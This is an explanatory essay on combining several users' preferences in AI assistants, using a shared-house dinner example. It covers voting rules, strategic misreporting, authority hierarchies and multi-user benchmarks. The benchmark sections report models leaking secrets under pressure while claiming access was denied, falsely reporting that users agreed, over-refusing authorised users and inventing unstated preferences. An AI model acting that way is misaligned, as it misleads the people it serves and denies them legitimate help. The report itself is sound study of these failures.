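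The probabilities are less obvious when the majorities differ in size. Suppose two people rank Thai first, then pizza, then the diner; two rank the diner first, then Thai, then pizza; and one ranks pizza first, then the diner, then Thai. Thai beats pizza by four to one, pizza beats the diner by three to two, and the diner beats Thai by three to two. The maximal lottery gives the diner a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each. The diner gets the highest probability because it beats Thai, which has the largest victory.

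Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, recommend maximal lotteries for language models. They show that this rule is approximated by Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. They also cite a proof that only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions that allow for chance. Gölz and colleagues add that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion their bound allows, even when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

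None of this helps a steady minority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. For the five housemates from the start of this section, it chooses the diner every Friday, so Dev and Elif always get their last choice. Picking a random person's favourite would give them Thai on two Fridays in five, but Alipour and Goyal found that this rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average user and not each subgroup. It explores giving different groups different lotteries, which is possible for a chatbot that answers people separately but not for a house that shares one dinner.

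Another approach is to train for the group that does worst. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, among the alternatives for people with varied preferences. As its name suggests, the method applies maximin, but to groups of people with similar preferences instead of to individuals. The result depends on who belongs to which group. Suppose Thai is worth 0.9 to Ana and Ben but 0.1 to Chloe, and the diner is worth 0.2 to Dev and Elif. If the assistant treats Ana, Ben and Chloe as one group, their average for Thai is 0.63, and it chooses Thai. If it compares individuals, it chooses the diner, because Chloe would be worse off with Thai than anyone would be at the diner.

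Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that works when the groups are unknown. It learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests hidden disagreement. Their data mixed comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, without recording which kind each one was. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This resembles maximin, since an answer that does badly by either standard gets a low score.

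### One account, several people

Suppose the whole house orders through one account, and the log doesn't record who placed each order. The log contains a cycle, with Thai chosen over pizza, pizza over the diner, and the diner over Thai. These choices might come from one person who is inconsistent or whose tastes change with the weather, but they might also come from two people who are each consistent. Ana, who ranks Thai first, pizza second and the diner third, could have made the first two choices, and Ben, who prefers the diner to Thai, could have made the third.

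If the assistant fitted one ordering anyway, it might get a ranking that none of the five housemates holds, such as the one their pooled comparisons produced (Thai first, then the diner, then pizza).

A longer log can show that one noisy ordering can't explain the choices, even when there is no cycle. In models that add independent random noise of the same kind to a fixed score for each option, choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if *x* beats *y* at least half the time and *y* beats *z* at least half the time, *x* must beat *z* at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. In the pooled log of the five housemates, the diner beats Thai 60 per cent of the time and Thai always beats pizza, so the diner should always beat pizza, but it does so only 60 per cent of the time.

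A mixture model looks for several orderings at once. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which

$$P(x\succ y)=\sum_k \pi_k\Big[\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x)-r_k(y)\big)\Big]$$

Each choice follows one of several sets of scores, and a share $\pi_k$ of the choices follows set $r_k$. A chooser using $r_k$ picks at random with probability $\alpha_k$. The only mixture of strict orderings that reproduces every percentage in the five housemates' pooled log has two orderings, with shares of 60 and 40 per cent.

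Other logs are less informative. If Ben and Dev had exactly opposite rankings and used the account equally often, every comparison would split evenly. One indifferent person would produce the same log, and so would any other pair with opposite rankings. To separate these cases, the assistant would need to know which choices were made by the same person, for example by tracking which phone they came from.

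Chawla and colleagues tested their model mainly on choices made by language models. They asked seven language models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Most of the results were inconsistent with a single noisy ordering, and the inconsistency remained when the wording and order of the options were fixed. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did.

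They also fitted the mixture to one pooled set of human answers to the moral dilemmas. One component, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours protecting children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, favours protecting doctors and executives. Averaging would have hidden the second. But nobody checked these components against the people who gave the answers, so they may not correspond to two groups of people.

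The factual questions give another reason for caution, because several orderings can come from confusion about a fact rather than from different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third by population among 50 US cities in some of its orderings and forty-first in another. Likewise, a mixture fitted to the house's account could produce an "extra person" who is really Ana when she is tired. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate several orderings from errors that are correlated across options. In their simulations, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, which is the number of people in the house.

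Even with a correct mixture, the assistant would still have to choose how to combine the orderings. The mixture's weights measure how often each ordering was in use, so if Dev places most of the orders, using those weights to choose Friday's dinner would give Dev the most say.

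## When users act to sway the assistant

The methods described so far treat each housemate's behaviour as evidence of what that person wants. This evidence weakens once people know the assistant will use it to decide for the whole house, because they then have a reason to behave differently.

### The thermostat

Suppose the assistant also controls the heating in the living room. It infers each person's ideal temperature from how they set the heating when they are home alone, and averages the results. Ana wants 20 degrees and Ben wants 24, so the room should be at 22. But if Ben sets the heating to 28 whenever he is alone, the assistant averages 20 and 28, and he gets the 24 he wants.

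Ben's setting of 28 now has two explanations. He may actually want 28, or he may want 24 and know about the averaging. An assistant that suspected the second could correct for it. Someone who wants *x* and expects the assistant to average it with 20 will act as if he wanted 2*x* − 20, so a setting of 28 would mean he wants 24. But if Ben learns about this correction, he can set the heating to 36. The assistant then infers that he wants 28, and the average is 24 again. The assistant has to know what Ben believes about its method to interpret his settings, and the settings alone don't show that.

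Ana can exaggerate too. If the dial runs from 10 to 30 degrees, she will end up choosing 10 and Ben 30, and the average is 20, which is what she wants. If the lowest setting is 16 instead, the average is 23. In both cases neither person can do better by changing only their own setting, so the temperature depends partly on the range the manufacturer gave the dial.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) offers experimental evidence that people adjust their behaviour to an algorithm. In the study, 750 people listened to songs on a custom music player. Participants told that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some said they ignored content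 they liked to avoid getting too much of it later. Participants were trying to improve their own recommendations and had no rival, so the study doesn't show how far someone would mislead an assistant to win a dispute with a housemate.

### What the median needs

Suppose Chloe joins them and wants 21 degrees, and the assistant now uses the median, the middle of the three ideal temperatures. The median of 20, 21 and 24 is 21. If Ben acts as if he wanted 28, or 40, the median is still 21. He could change it only by acting as if he wanted less than 21, which would make the room colder. If the assistant averaged the three temperatures instead, he could get his 24 degrees by acting as if he wanted 31.

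A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the others do. The median is strategyproof here, but only under certain conditions:

- The options must lie on a line, and everyone's preferences must be single-peaked, meaning that each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Suppose Ben likes 24 best, but if the room can't be properly warm he would rather have it cold enough for his thick jumper. He then prefers 20 to 21, and he can get 20 by acting as if he wanted 18.
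- The assistant must count each person once. If it took the median of every adjustment in a shared log, Ben could shift the result by touching the dial more often.
- With an even number of people, the assistant must not split the difference between the two middle values. For Ana and Ben alone, that would be the average again. Always taking the lower of the two would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it would favour whoever likes a cooler room.

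The median also ignores how much people care. If 21 degrees made Ben's joints ache and the other two would barely notice 23, the result would still be 21.

### Gibbard's theorem

Restaurants don't lie on an obvious line, so the median gives the assistant no general way to choose dinner. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule doesn't use chance, can produce at least three results, and has to work for any preferences people might have, then either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes have a reason to act strategically. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Gibbard's is about incentives. It applies to any procedure in which people's actions determine a result, so it covers an assistant that learns from a log as well as one that counts votes.

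Gibbard extended the theorem in 1978 to rules that use chance. If everyone always has an action that is best for them whatever the others do, the rule must pick at random among procedures of two kinds. One kind can produce only two results, and the other lets a single person choose from a fixed set of possibilities.

The random-dictator rule is a lottery of the second kind. The assistant picks a housemate at random and orders that person's favourite. Nobody gains by pretending, because a person's apparent favourite matters only if the assistant picks them, and in that case they want their real favourite ordered. However, the rule never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two people each value their own favourite at 0.6, a compromise at 0.4 and the other's favourite at 0. The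 compromise has a total value of 0.8, but the random-dictator rule always produces a total of 0.6.

Payments can also discourage people from exaggerating their preferences, if they value money and results on the same scale. Suppose eating Thai food instead of going to the diner is worth \$3 to Ana, and going to the diner instead is worth \$5 to Ben. In the standard version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the assistant chooses the option with the highest total value, and anyone who changes the result pays the amount that everyone else loses by the change. The diner wins and Ben pays \$3. If Ana claimed that Thai was worth \$6 to her, she would get it but pay \$5 for something worth \$3. Like any scale based on money, this favours the rich.

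Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020), in *smartSDH*, tried a version of this mechanism for five months with 27 people who shared an office. Participants reported how many points they would give up for one of three brightness levels, and the points gave them chances to win gift cards. Average satisfaction with the lighting fell from 3.44 out of 5 in the first seven weeks to 2.96 in the last seven. Some participants said they were too busy to keep reporting their preferences, and some doubted that the system was choosing the best setting for the group. The study didn't measure whether people reported honestly, so it doesn't show whether the incentives worked.

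### When misleading behaviour is costly

Sometimes the behaviour that the assistant learns from also affects the user directly. To convince the assistant that he likes 28 degrees, Ben has to sit in a room at 28 degrees. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues built a model around this trade-off.

In an assistance game, a person knows their own reward function and an assistant has to learn it while trying to maximise it. A multi-principal assistance game has one assistant and several people, each with a private reward function. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues studied, the people act first, which earns them rewards and gives the assistant demonstrations of what they want. The assistant then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. It cares about the total, but each person cares only about their own share, so they may have a reason to mislead it. Person *i* chooses a demonstration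 $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\kappa R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[R_i\big(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\big)\big]$$

where $R_i$ is that person's reward function, $\tau_{-i}$ stands for the other people's demonstrations, and *g* turns all the demonstrations into what the assistant does. The number κ measures how much the person's own actions matter to them compared with the assistant's.

If κ is zero, Gibbard's theorem applies in full. If κ is large enough, everyone does best to demonstrate what they like most, whatever rule the assistant uses. Let *M* be the most that a person could gain from the assistant's action, and let δ be the smallest loss from demonstrating something other than a favourite. A person who misleads the assistant then loses at least κδ and gains at most *M*, so they end up worse off if κ is greater than *M*/δ. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement "collegial".

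An earlier version of the work, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), shows how this applies to repeated choices. Suppose the diner is worth 1 to Ben and sushi 0.8, and the assistant assumes his favourite is whatever he orders most often when alone. To pass sushi off as his favourite, he has to order it at least half the time, and he loses 0.2 each time he does. If faking can gain him at most 1 per shared dinner, it can't benefit him once he eats alone more than ten times for each shared dinner. If the house eats together every Friday, he has only six other dinners a week, so this guarantee doesn't apply, though faking might still not be worthwhile.

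A smaller κ can still help. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people voting among three options, where ties are broken at random and each person's utilities add up to 1. A voter can gain by abandoning their favourite only when the other two votes are split between that voter's second and third choices. Voting sincerely then produces a three-way tie worth a third on average, so the voter gains by switching to their second choice if it is worth more than a third. This holds for one third of all possible sets of utilities. If voters also have to live with the option they vote for, and this matters as much to them as the group's result, the share falls to one ninth.

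The κ needed to make people honest depends on the task. In a simulation with two people on a small grid, where the assistant learned one reward function from both people's paths, the strategic person became honest only when κ exceeded about 100. In the earlier version's simulation, the same person did best to be honest when paired with one partner and to mislead the assistant when paired with another.

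These results assume that people know exactly what they want, choose perfectly, care only about their own rewards, and like the same things alone and in company. To maximise the sum of people's rewards, the assistant would also need a common scale for measuring them. The guarantee may also weaken as the assistant becomes more useful, because people who let it choose more of their dinners get less of their reward from their own choices.

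Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the assistant needs. If Ana and Ben each show only their favourite, the assistant can't find the compromise worth 0.8. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the assistant grant each person's request for an option only the first time they make it. Someone who prefers rewards sooner will then request options in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking. In the worst case, the best option's total reward is larger than this method's by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

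### Training methods that resist misreporting

People who compare answers to train a language model can also gain by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this to the Borda count, which standard reward learning applies implicitly. In the earlier Borda example with five housemates, Thai beat the diner by seven points to six. If Ana and Ben, who like the diner best, pretended to like Thai least, Thai would drop to five points and the diner would win.

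Methods that add up people's inferred rewards can be manipulated in a similar way. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), Ana cares only about flavour and Ben only about portion size. One restaurant scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 for flavour and 0 for portions. The first wins with a total reward of 1 against 0.75. If Ana pretends to dislike large portions as much as Ben likes them, their rewards for portion size cancel and the second restaurant wins on flavour. She gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

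Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard's theorem and a related result by Mark Satterthwaite to prove a limit on strategyproof training methods, which resist such tricks. In the worst case, any strategyproof method serving *k* people achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward, or a fifth for five people.

They also propose an approximately strategyproof method. It estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature, takes the median weight for every feature, and allows for uncertainty by judging each policy by its lowest plausible score. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each person makes more comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the whole range of what the system might do. If the number of people grows as well, the average reward approaches the best possible, so five housemates would benefit little from that part of the guarantee. The method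 also requires that the system can vary each feature independently. A thermostat that controls temperature and humidity separately might qualify, but an assistant ordering dinner can't combine the Thai restaurant's flavour with the diner's portions.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, from 2026, considers a model that always chooses between two answers, with people voting separately on each choice. Only the direction of a person's preference counts, so nobody can gain by exaggerating its strength. In the random-dictator version, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. If 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer, the model gives that answer 80 per cent of the time. Developers can at least closely approximate this with a single model, instead of training one for each person.

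By contrast, ordinary training on noisy choices rewards exaggeration. If Ben prefers the diner to Thai by one unit and β is 1, he would choose the diner 73 per cent of the time. If he chooses it every time instead, the trained model will choose it more often. The paper proves that if people always choose the option they prefer, and each person provides the same share of the comparisons for every question, ordinary training becomes a random dictatorship and the incentive to exaggerate disappears. This result applies to a model that varies its answers as people do. If developers made the model always give the highest-scoring answer, the incentive from the Borda count would return.

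The paper used real people's choices in four areas to estimate how much benefit is lost under the random-dictator version. It measured benefit relative to choosing between the two options at random. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides, so a margin of 0.66 means an average split of 83 to 17.

| Decision | Majority margin | Possible benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
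| Which patient gets a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which answer a language model gives | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Who receives donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a runaway car spares | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, partly because the model sometimes gives the answer that most people reject. If four in five people prefer one answer and everyone cares equally, giving it four times in five provides only 60 per cent of the benefit of always giving it. A majority vote on each question would avoid that loss and also be strategyproof, but people who were always in the minority would never get the answer they prefer. In the four datasets, when people's choices were nearly free of noise, the random-dictator version spread benefits more evenly than the other methods tested.

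These losses are moderate compared with the worst case, in which a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible benefit, as can happen with preferences like those in the Pell Grant example. The estimates also assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that benefits add up across questions. If Ben minded the diner only when the house had also eaten there the week before, separate votes on each Friday's dinner would not reflect that preference, and he could again have a reason to vote strategically.

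## Ranking users by authority and testing assistants

The house could avoid combining five people's preferences by giving the assistant an authority rule, which sets in advance whose instructions prevail in a conflict. Suppose the housemates rank Ana first, then Ben, Chloe, Dev and Elif. The assistant does what Ana asks, then as much of what Ben asks as is still possible, and so on. If Ana wants Thai and Ben wants the diner, it orders Thai. If Ben only wants a meal without peanuts, it can satisfy both.

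A strict ranking doesn't require a common scale, because Ana's slightest preference outweighs everyone else's strongest. A weighted sum would give the same result only with very unequal weights. If everyone's numbers run from 0 to 1 and the smallest gap between Ana's numbers for any two places is 0.05, her weight would have to be more than 80 times that of each of the other four to guarantee that they couldn't outvote her. A strict ranking also removes most reasons to exaggerate. If Ana never counts two places as equal, the others can't change which restaurant the assistant picks, whatever they claim to like.

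The assistant still has to work out what Ana means by "something light", and what she would want on a night when she says nothing. It also has to identify which messages are hers, since anyone who can impersonate her gets her authority. The ranking can vary by subject. For example, Ana might decide about food, while Dev, who pays the energy bill, decides about heating.

### What the developers' rules cover

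OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) sorts instructions into five levels of authority:

- root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
- system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users
- instructions from developers who build products on the models
- instructions from users
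- guidelines, which a model can drop if the context suggests that the user wants something else

Quoted text and tool output have no authority by default. If a restaurant's website contains the words "order two of everything", the assistant should ignore them.

These levels settle a conflict between a developer and a user, but Ana and Ben are both users. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later message supersedes the earlier one. That makes sense when one person changes their mind, but in a shared conversation the rule, read literally, would let the last speaker decide. If Ana asked for Thai and Ben asked for the diner five minutes later, the assistant would order from the diner unless Ana wrote again before the order went in. The format this version describes also has a single role for end users and no separate field for which of them wrote a message, so an app would have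 to add their names to the text.

A developer could fill the gap, because developers' instructions outrank users'. The developer of the house's assistant could tell it to follow Ana on food and Dev on heating. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, addresses this case more directly by allowing an operator (a business or person who builds a product on Claude) to say how Claude should prioritise different users. One user might have authority over a project's design and another over its resources, much as in a large organisation.

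OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version updates the rules for conflicting instructions and adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026),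 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two latest versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

### Group chats in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced a pilot of shared conversations in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November, and a week later the company began extending it to users worldwide. People could share an invitation link with up to 20 others, and ChatGPT replied or stayed quiet depending on the flow of the conversation. Suggested uses included "finding a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes".

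The launch post describes some rules about authority over the chat itself, but none for settling disagreements about the restaurant. Members could remove one another, but not the group's creator. If someone under 18 took part, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone. Each reply counted only towards the usage limit of the member ChatGPT was responding to.

ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory in group chats or create new memories from them, so it could not reveal Ben's private conversations to Ana. But it also had no record of what each person usually ordered, and could learn their tastes only from what they said or shared in the chat.

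ChatGPT users have been unable to create or join new group chats since 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, people can still read their old chats. Those in the UK can no longer send messages in them, while those elsewhere can do so as long as messaging stays enabled. OpenAI said it was simplifying the product and still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative, so the closure is not evidence that ChatGPT was bad at helping groups decide.

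### Testing whether models follow a ranking

Yang and colleagues built a set of tests called Muses-Bench to measure how well language models serve several users under explicit rules. Its three scenarios start from the weighted sum of users' utilities described earlier, but each sets different weights, utilities and permitted actions.

| Scenario | Rule given to the model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | the person with more authority prevails | choose which requests to accept, and carry them out |
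| Protected information | only the people on a list may see it | answer those people and refuse everyone else |
| Meeting scheduling | everyone counts equally, and all required people must be able to attend | find a time |

In one conflict, a chief executive wants to stop the development of new models, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Yang and colleagues score how well a model chooses which requests to accept. They double the number it rightly accepted, then divide by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. A model that should accept four requests, but accepts three of them and two others, scores 6/9, or 67 per cent. They separately score whether the model meets the requirements of the requests that should prevail, such as a 100-word limit.

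They tested 26 models. These four had the highest average scores:

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Helping authorised people | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

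The best models were good at choosing between conflicting requests, but they were still worse at carrying requests out when there was a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2 per cent of the requirements when people's requests were compatible and 86.8 per cent when they conflicted. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, dropped less, from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent. Some models also applied the ranking too harshly. GPT-5.2 accepted fewer than half of the requests it should have. An assistant making this mistake might order Ana's Thai food but ignore Ben's compatible request to leave out the peanuts.

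An assistant can score well on keeping secrets by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol gave away almost nothing to unauthorised people, but it gave authorised people what they needed only 60 per cent of the time. Secrets also became less safe as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. In one transcript, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused someone access to a vault, then gave that person the secret session ID after more pressure, while still saying access was prohibited.

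Testing an assistant with one person at a time can give the wrong impression of how it handles a group. In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues repeated the conversations about protected information without the other users. GPT-5.2 helped authorised people almost every time, up from 60 per cent, but it leaked secrets in 32 per cent of the conversations with an attacker, up from zero. The presence of other people made leaks worse for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose privacy score fell by 20 points over a conversation with several users and by 7 with the attacker alone.

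Scheduling was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases, and its success rate was 10 points lower when people revealed some of their constraints only if asked. In one transcript, Rupert said he could attend only at 11:00 or 14:00, and Llama 3 70B announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30.

The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of who said what. When a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, scheduling success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models in that comparison. The absolute scores also depend on which language model plays the users. Replacing it with a weaker one lowered scheduling success by 3 to 28 points.

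The researchers set the weights in these tests, so the tests measure obedience to a rule. A model that followed the chief executive perfectly would not show that the chief executive should decide, and a model that could only obey should do just as well if the ranking were reversed. Yang and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for meeting the requirements fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly followed its own assumption that senior people should prevail.

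Yang and colleagues call their fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". They think authority in a real product should come from an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on things such as ownership, delegation and consent. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work.

### Whether models recognise missing preferences

An assistant can follow its rule and still act on a preference that nobody expressed. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models recognise when people's stated preferences don't settle a question. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B lists of preferences, many with 50 to 200 items, and asked each type of question 30 times. Some questions had an answer that followed from the lists. For similar questions that had no such answer, a model was right only if it said so.

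Some questions concerned bundles of items. Suppose Ana ranks Thai first, then sushi, pizza and the diner, and the assistant has to infer whether she would rather have Thai and the diner over two Fridays or sushi and pizza. Her ranking doesn't determine the answer, because Thai is better than both sushi and pizza but the diner is worse than both. If she cares about the total and her utilities are 100, 99, 5 and 0, sushi and pizza win by 104 to 100. If sushi is worth only 50, Thai and the diner win by 100 to 55.

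On questions like this, each of the four models chose the bundle with the single best item at least 80 per cent of the time, whichever kind of preference list it had. They did so even when the other bundle was much larger, in some cases 20 items against one. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues also gave credit for answers that stated the assumption, accuracy rose by at most 17 percentage points and stayed far below the nearly perfect accuracy on questions where the rankings did determine the preferred bundle.

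The models made other assumptions too. When they were asked to rank four items and a person's list included only two of them, they nearly always ranked all four, even though the question included the words "if known". Sometimes they completed a list in alphabetical order. When they were asked how many people preferred one item to another, they often counted people who had listed the first but not the second.

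That last assumption is often reasonable. If Elif says she likes the diner best, then sushi, and doesn't mention pizza, most people would guess that she prefers the diner to pizza. An assistant that never made such guesses would be tiresome. But Elif's answer doesn't show whether she prefers pizza to Thai, and an assistant that ranked them alphabetically would be inventing a preference. Even a sensible guess can mislead the others in the house if the assistant reports it as something she said.

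Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped, though the improvement varied by task. When the questions were about whether one item ranked above another in an incomplete set of comparisons, the option made Gemini 2.5 Pro better at recognising open questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose it even when the comparisons settled the answer. Explicit instructions not to make assumptions didn't reliably solve the problem. Letting the models write programs didn't help with bundles either, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

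The problem can have no solution even when everyone's preferences are complete. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are thinking of swapping bedrooms. Ana and Chloe both like Ben's room best and their own second best. Ben likes his own room least and the other two equally. They want an arrangement that no group could improve on by trading their original rooms among themselves, where an improvement means that someone in the group gains and nobody in it loses. If Ben swaps with Ana, he and Chloe could improve on that by swapping instead, because Chloe would gain and Ben would lose nothing. If he swaps with Chloe, he and Ana could improve on that in the same way. Some group could also improve on every other arrangement.

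Hosseini and colleagues gave the models larger problems of this kind. When the instructions allowed the models to report that no solution existed, the models identified more of the impossible cases but also declared more of the solvable ones impossible. An assistant therefore needs to be able to report that a problem has no solution, but sometimes doing so is weak evidence that it can tell which problems have none.

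### Checks for a shared assistant

Someone deciding whether to trust an assistant with a household can use these results to design a few simple tests. Each test needs a second one in which the opposite response is correct, because an assistant could pass many single tests by always refusing, always admitting ignorance or always giving in.

| What to check | Test | Partner test |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps users apart | Ben says in private that he is short of money, and Ana asks why the assistant ruled out sushi | Ben asks what he told it |
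| It flags gaps | Ask which of two places Elif prefers when she has mentioned neither | Ask about two places she has ranked |
| It states its rule | Ask how it settles disagreements, then give it one | Reverse the ranking and repeat the disagreement |
| It lets users contest the result | Ben shows that it recorded his preference wrongly | Ben repeats his demand without a new reason |

Tests of whether an assistant can tell users apart should run over a long conversation with everyone present, since a model that protects Ben's secret at first may reveal it later. They should also check whether the assistant tracks who said what. If Dev can't eat before eight and Chloe wants to eat by seven, the assistant should report a conflict instead of saying they agree.

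When missing information could change the dinner order, the assistant should ask for it. If it orders without asking, it shouldn't claim to know the person's view, and if it has to guess, it should tell the household what it assumed.

An assistant's decisions are better evidence of the rule it follows than its explanation is. Hosseini and colleagues found that models' reasoning often appeared to aim for one standard, such as a stable match, but the result they chose violated it. If an assistant says that Ana decides about food, ranking Ben above her should change the food order from her choice to his. If the order stays the same, the assistant may be following whoever sounds most confident or wrote last. Writing the rule into the prompt may not fix this. When Yang and colleagues gave models a verified list of who had which authority and a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score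 rose by 7 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 6.

Muses-Bench doesn't measure whether users can contest a decision. Yang and colleagues recommend that they be able to, and propose studying how people challenge decisions and repair mistakes in an assistant's records. If Ben shows that the assistant confused his order with Dev's, it should correct the record and reconsider the dinner. Changing the order just because he complained again would reward persistence. Ben may also object to the ranking itself, for instance because nobody asked him before putting Ana first. The assistant can't settle that objection from its records, but it can tell him who set the ranking and how to ask for a change.

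## Whether choosing one ordering is empirical or ethical

Suppose two developers know every fact about the shared house, including what each housemate likes, how each would react to any dinner, and what the assistant would order over the next year under each rule for combining preferences. If they still disagree about which rule the assistant should follow, more data can't settle the matter. Their disagreement could be about any of four decisions.

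| Decision | What data could settle | What the developers could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | who eats the dinner, who pays for it, whom a late delivery wakes | whether the neighbour it wakes should have a say |
| Which evidence counts | how well Ana's orders and answers predict what she does later | whether to follow what she orders or what she says she should order |
| How to compare gains | how each person ranks lotteries, who falls ill after which meal | which changes count as equal gains for two people |
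| Which rule to use | what each rule orders, and whom it disappoints how often | whether two people's large losses matter more than three people's small gains |

### Who counts, and on what evidence

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the first decision "standing". One of his examples is a self-driving car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive. Speeding up saves them time, while everyone else gets the extra pollution. The car could learn its passengers' wishes perfectly and still ignore most of the people it affects. The house's assistant might leave out a guest who eats there most Fridays, or the chickens in the curry. Data can show how the guest and the chickens fare, but not whether the assistant should consider their interests.

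Baum illustrates the second decision, which he calls "measurement", with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would hurry, while one that followed her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Either method could be defended as measuring her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The estimated discount rates ran from minus 6 per cent, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains don't matter at all. Much of this spread seems to come from differences in how researchers measured the rates, so a developer's choice of method may also determine the result.

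A developer could try to follow what people would want after careful reflection. But Baum points to the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children. His preferences can't show whether that reflection improved his views. This second decision also includes the normative assumptions that an assistant needs to infer even one person's wants.

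Choosing whom to ask can matter as much as choosing how to ask them. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* imagine an AI tool that helps researchers review papers and learns most from those who write the longest reviews. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words, and a junior researcher working 60 hours a week writes 400. The tool learns the professor's style and becomes more useful to the professor, who then gives it even more data. In the slides' model of this loop, a 10 per cent advantage grows to 40 per cent after 15 rounds. Choices that change whose wishes the system learns are value choices. The slides conclude that every technical choice in preference learning is one, which is too strong, since a faster way of calculating the same estimates favours nobody.

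### Comparing gains and choosing a rule

List argues that comparisons between people rest on conventions, which is why data may not settle the third decision. Baum adds a harder case, in which people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If Chloe believes the house must never buy meat and Ben believes nobody may restrict what he eats, measuring the strength of their views could produce two infinite weights on opposite sides. A developer could cap the weights, but this would misrepresent their beliefs.

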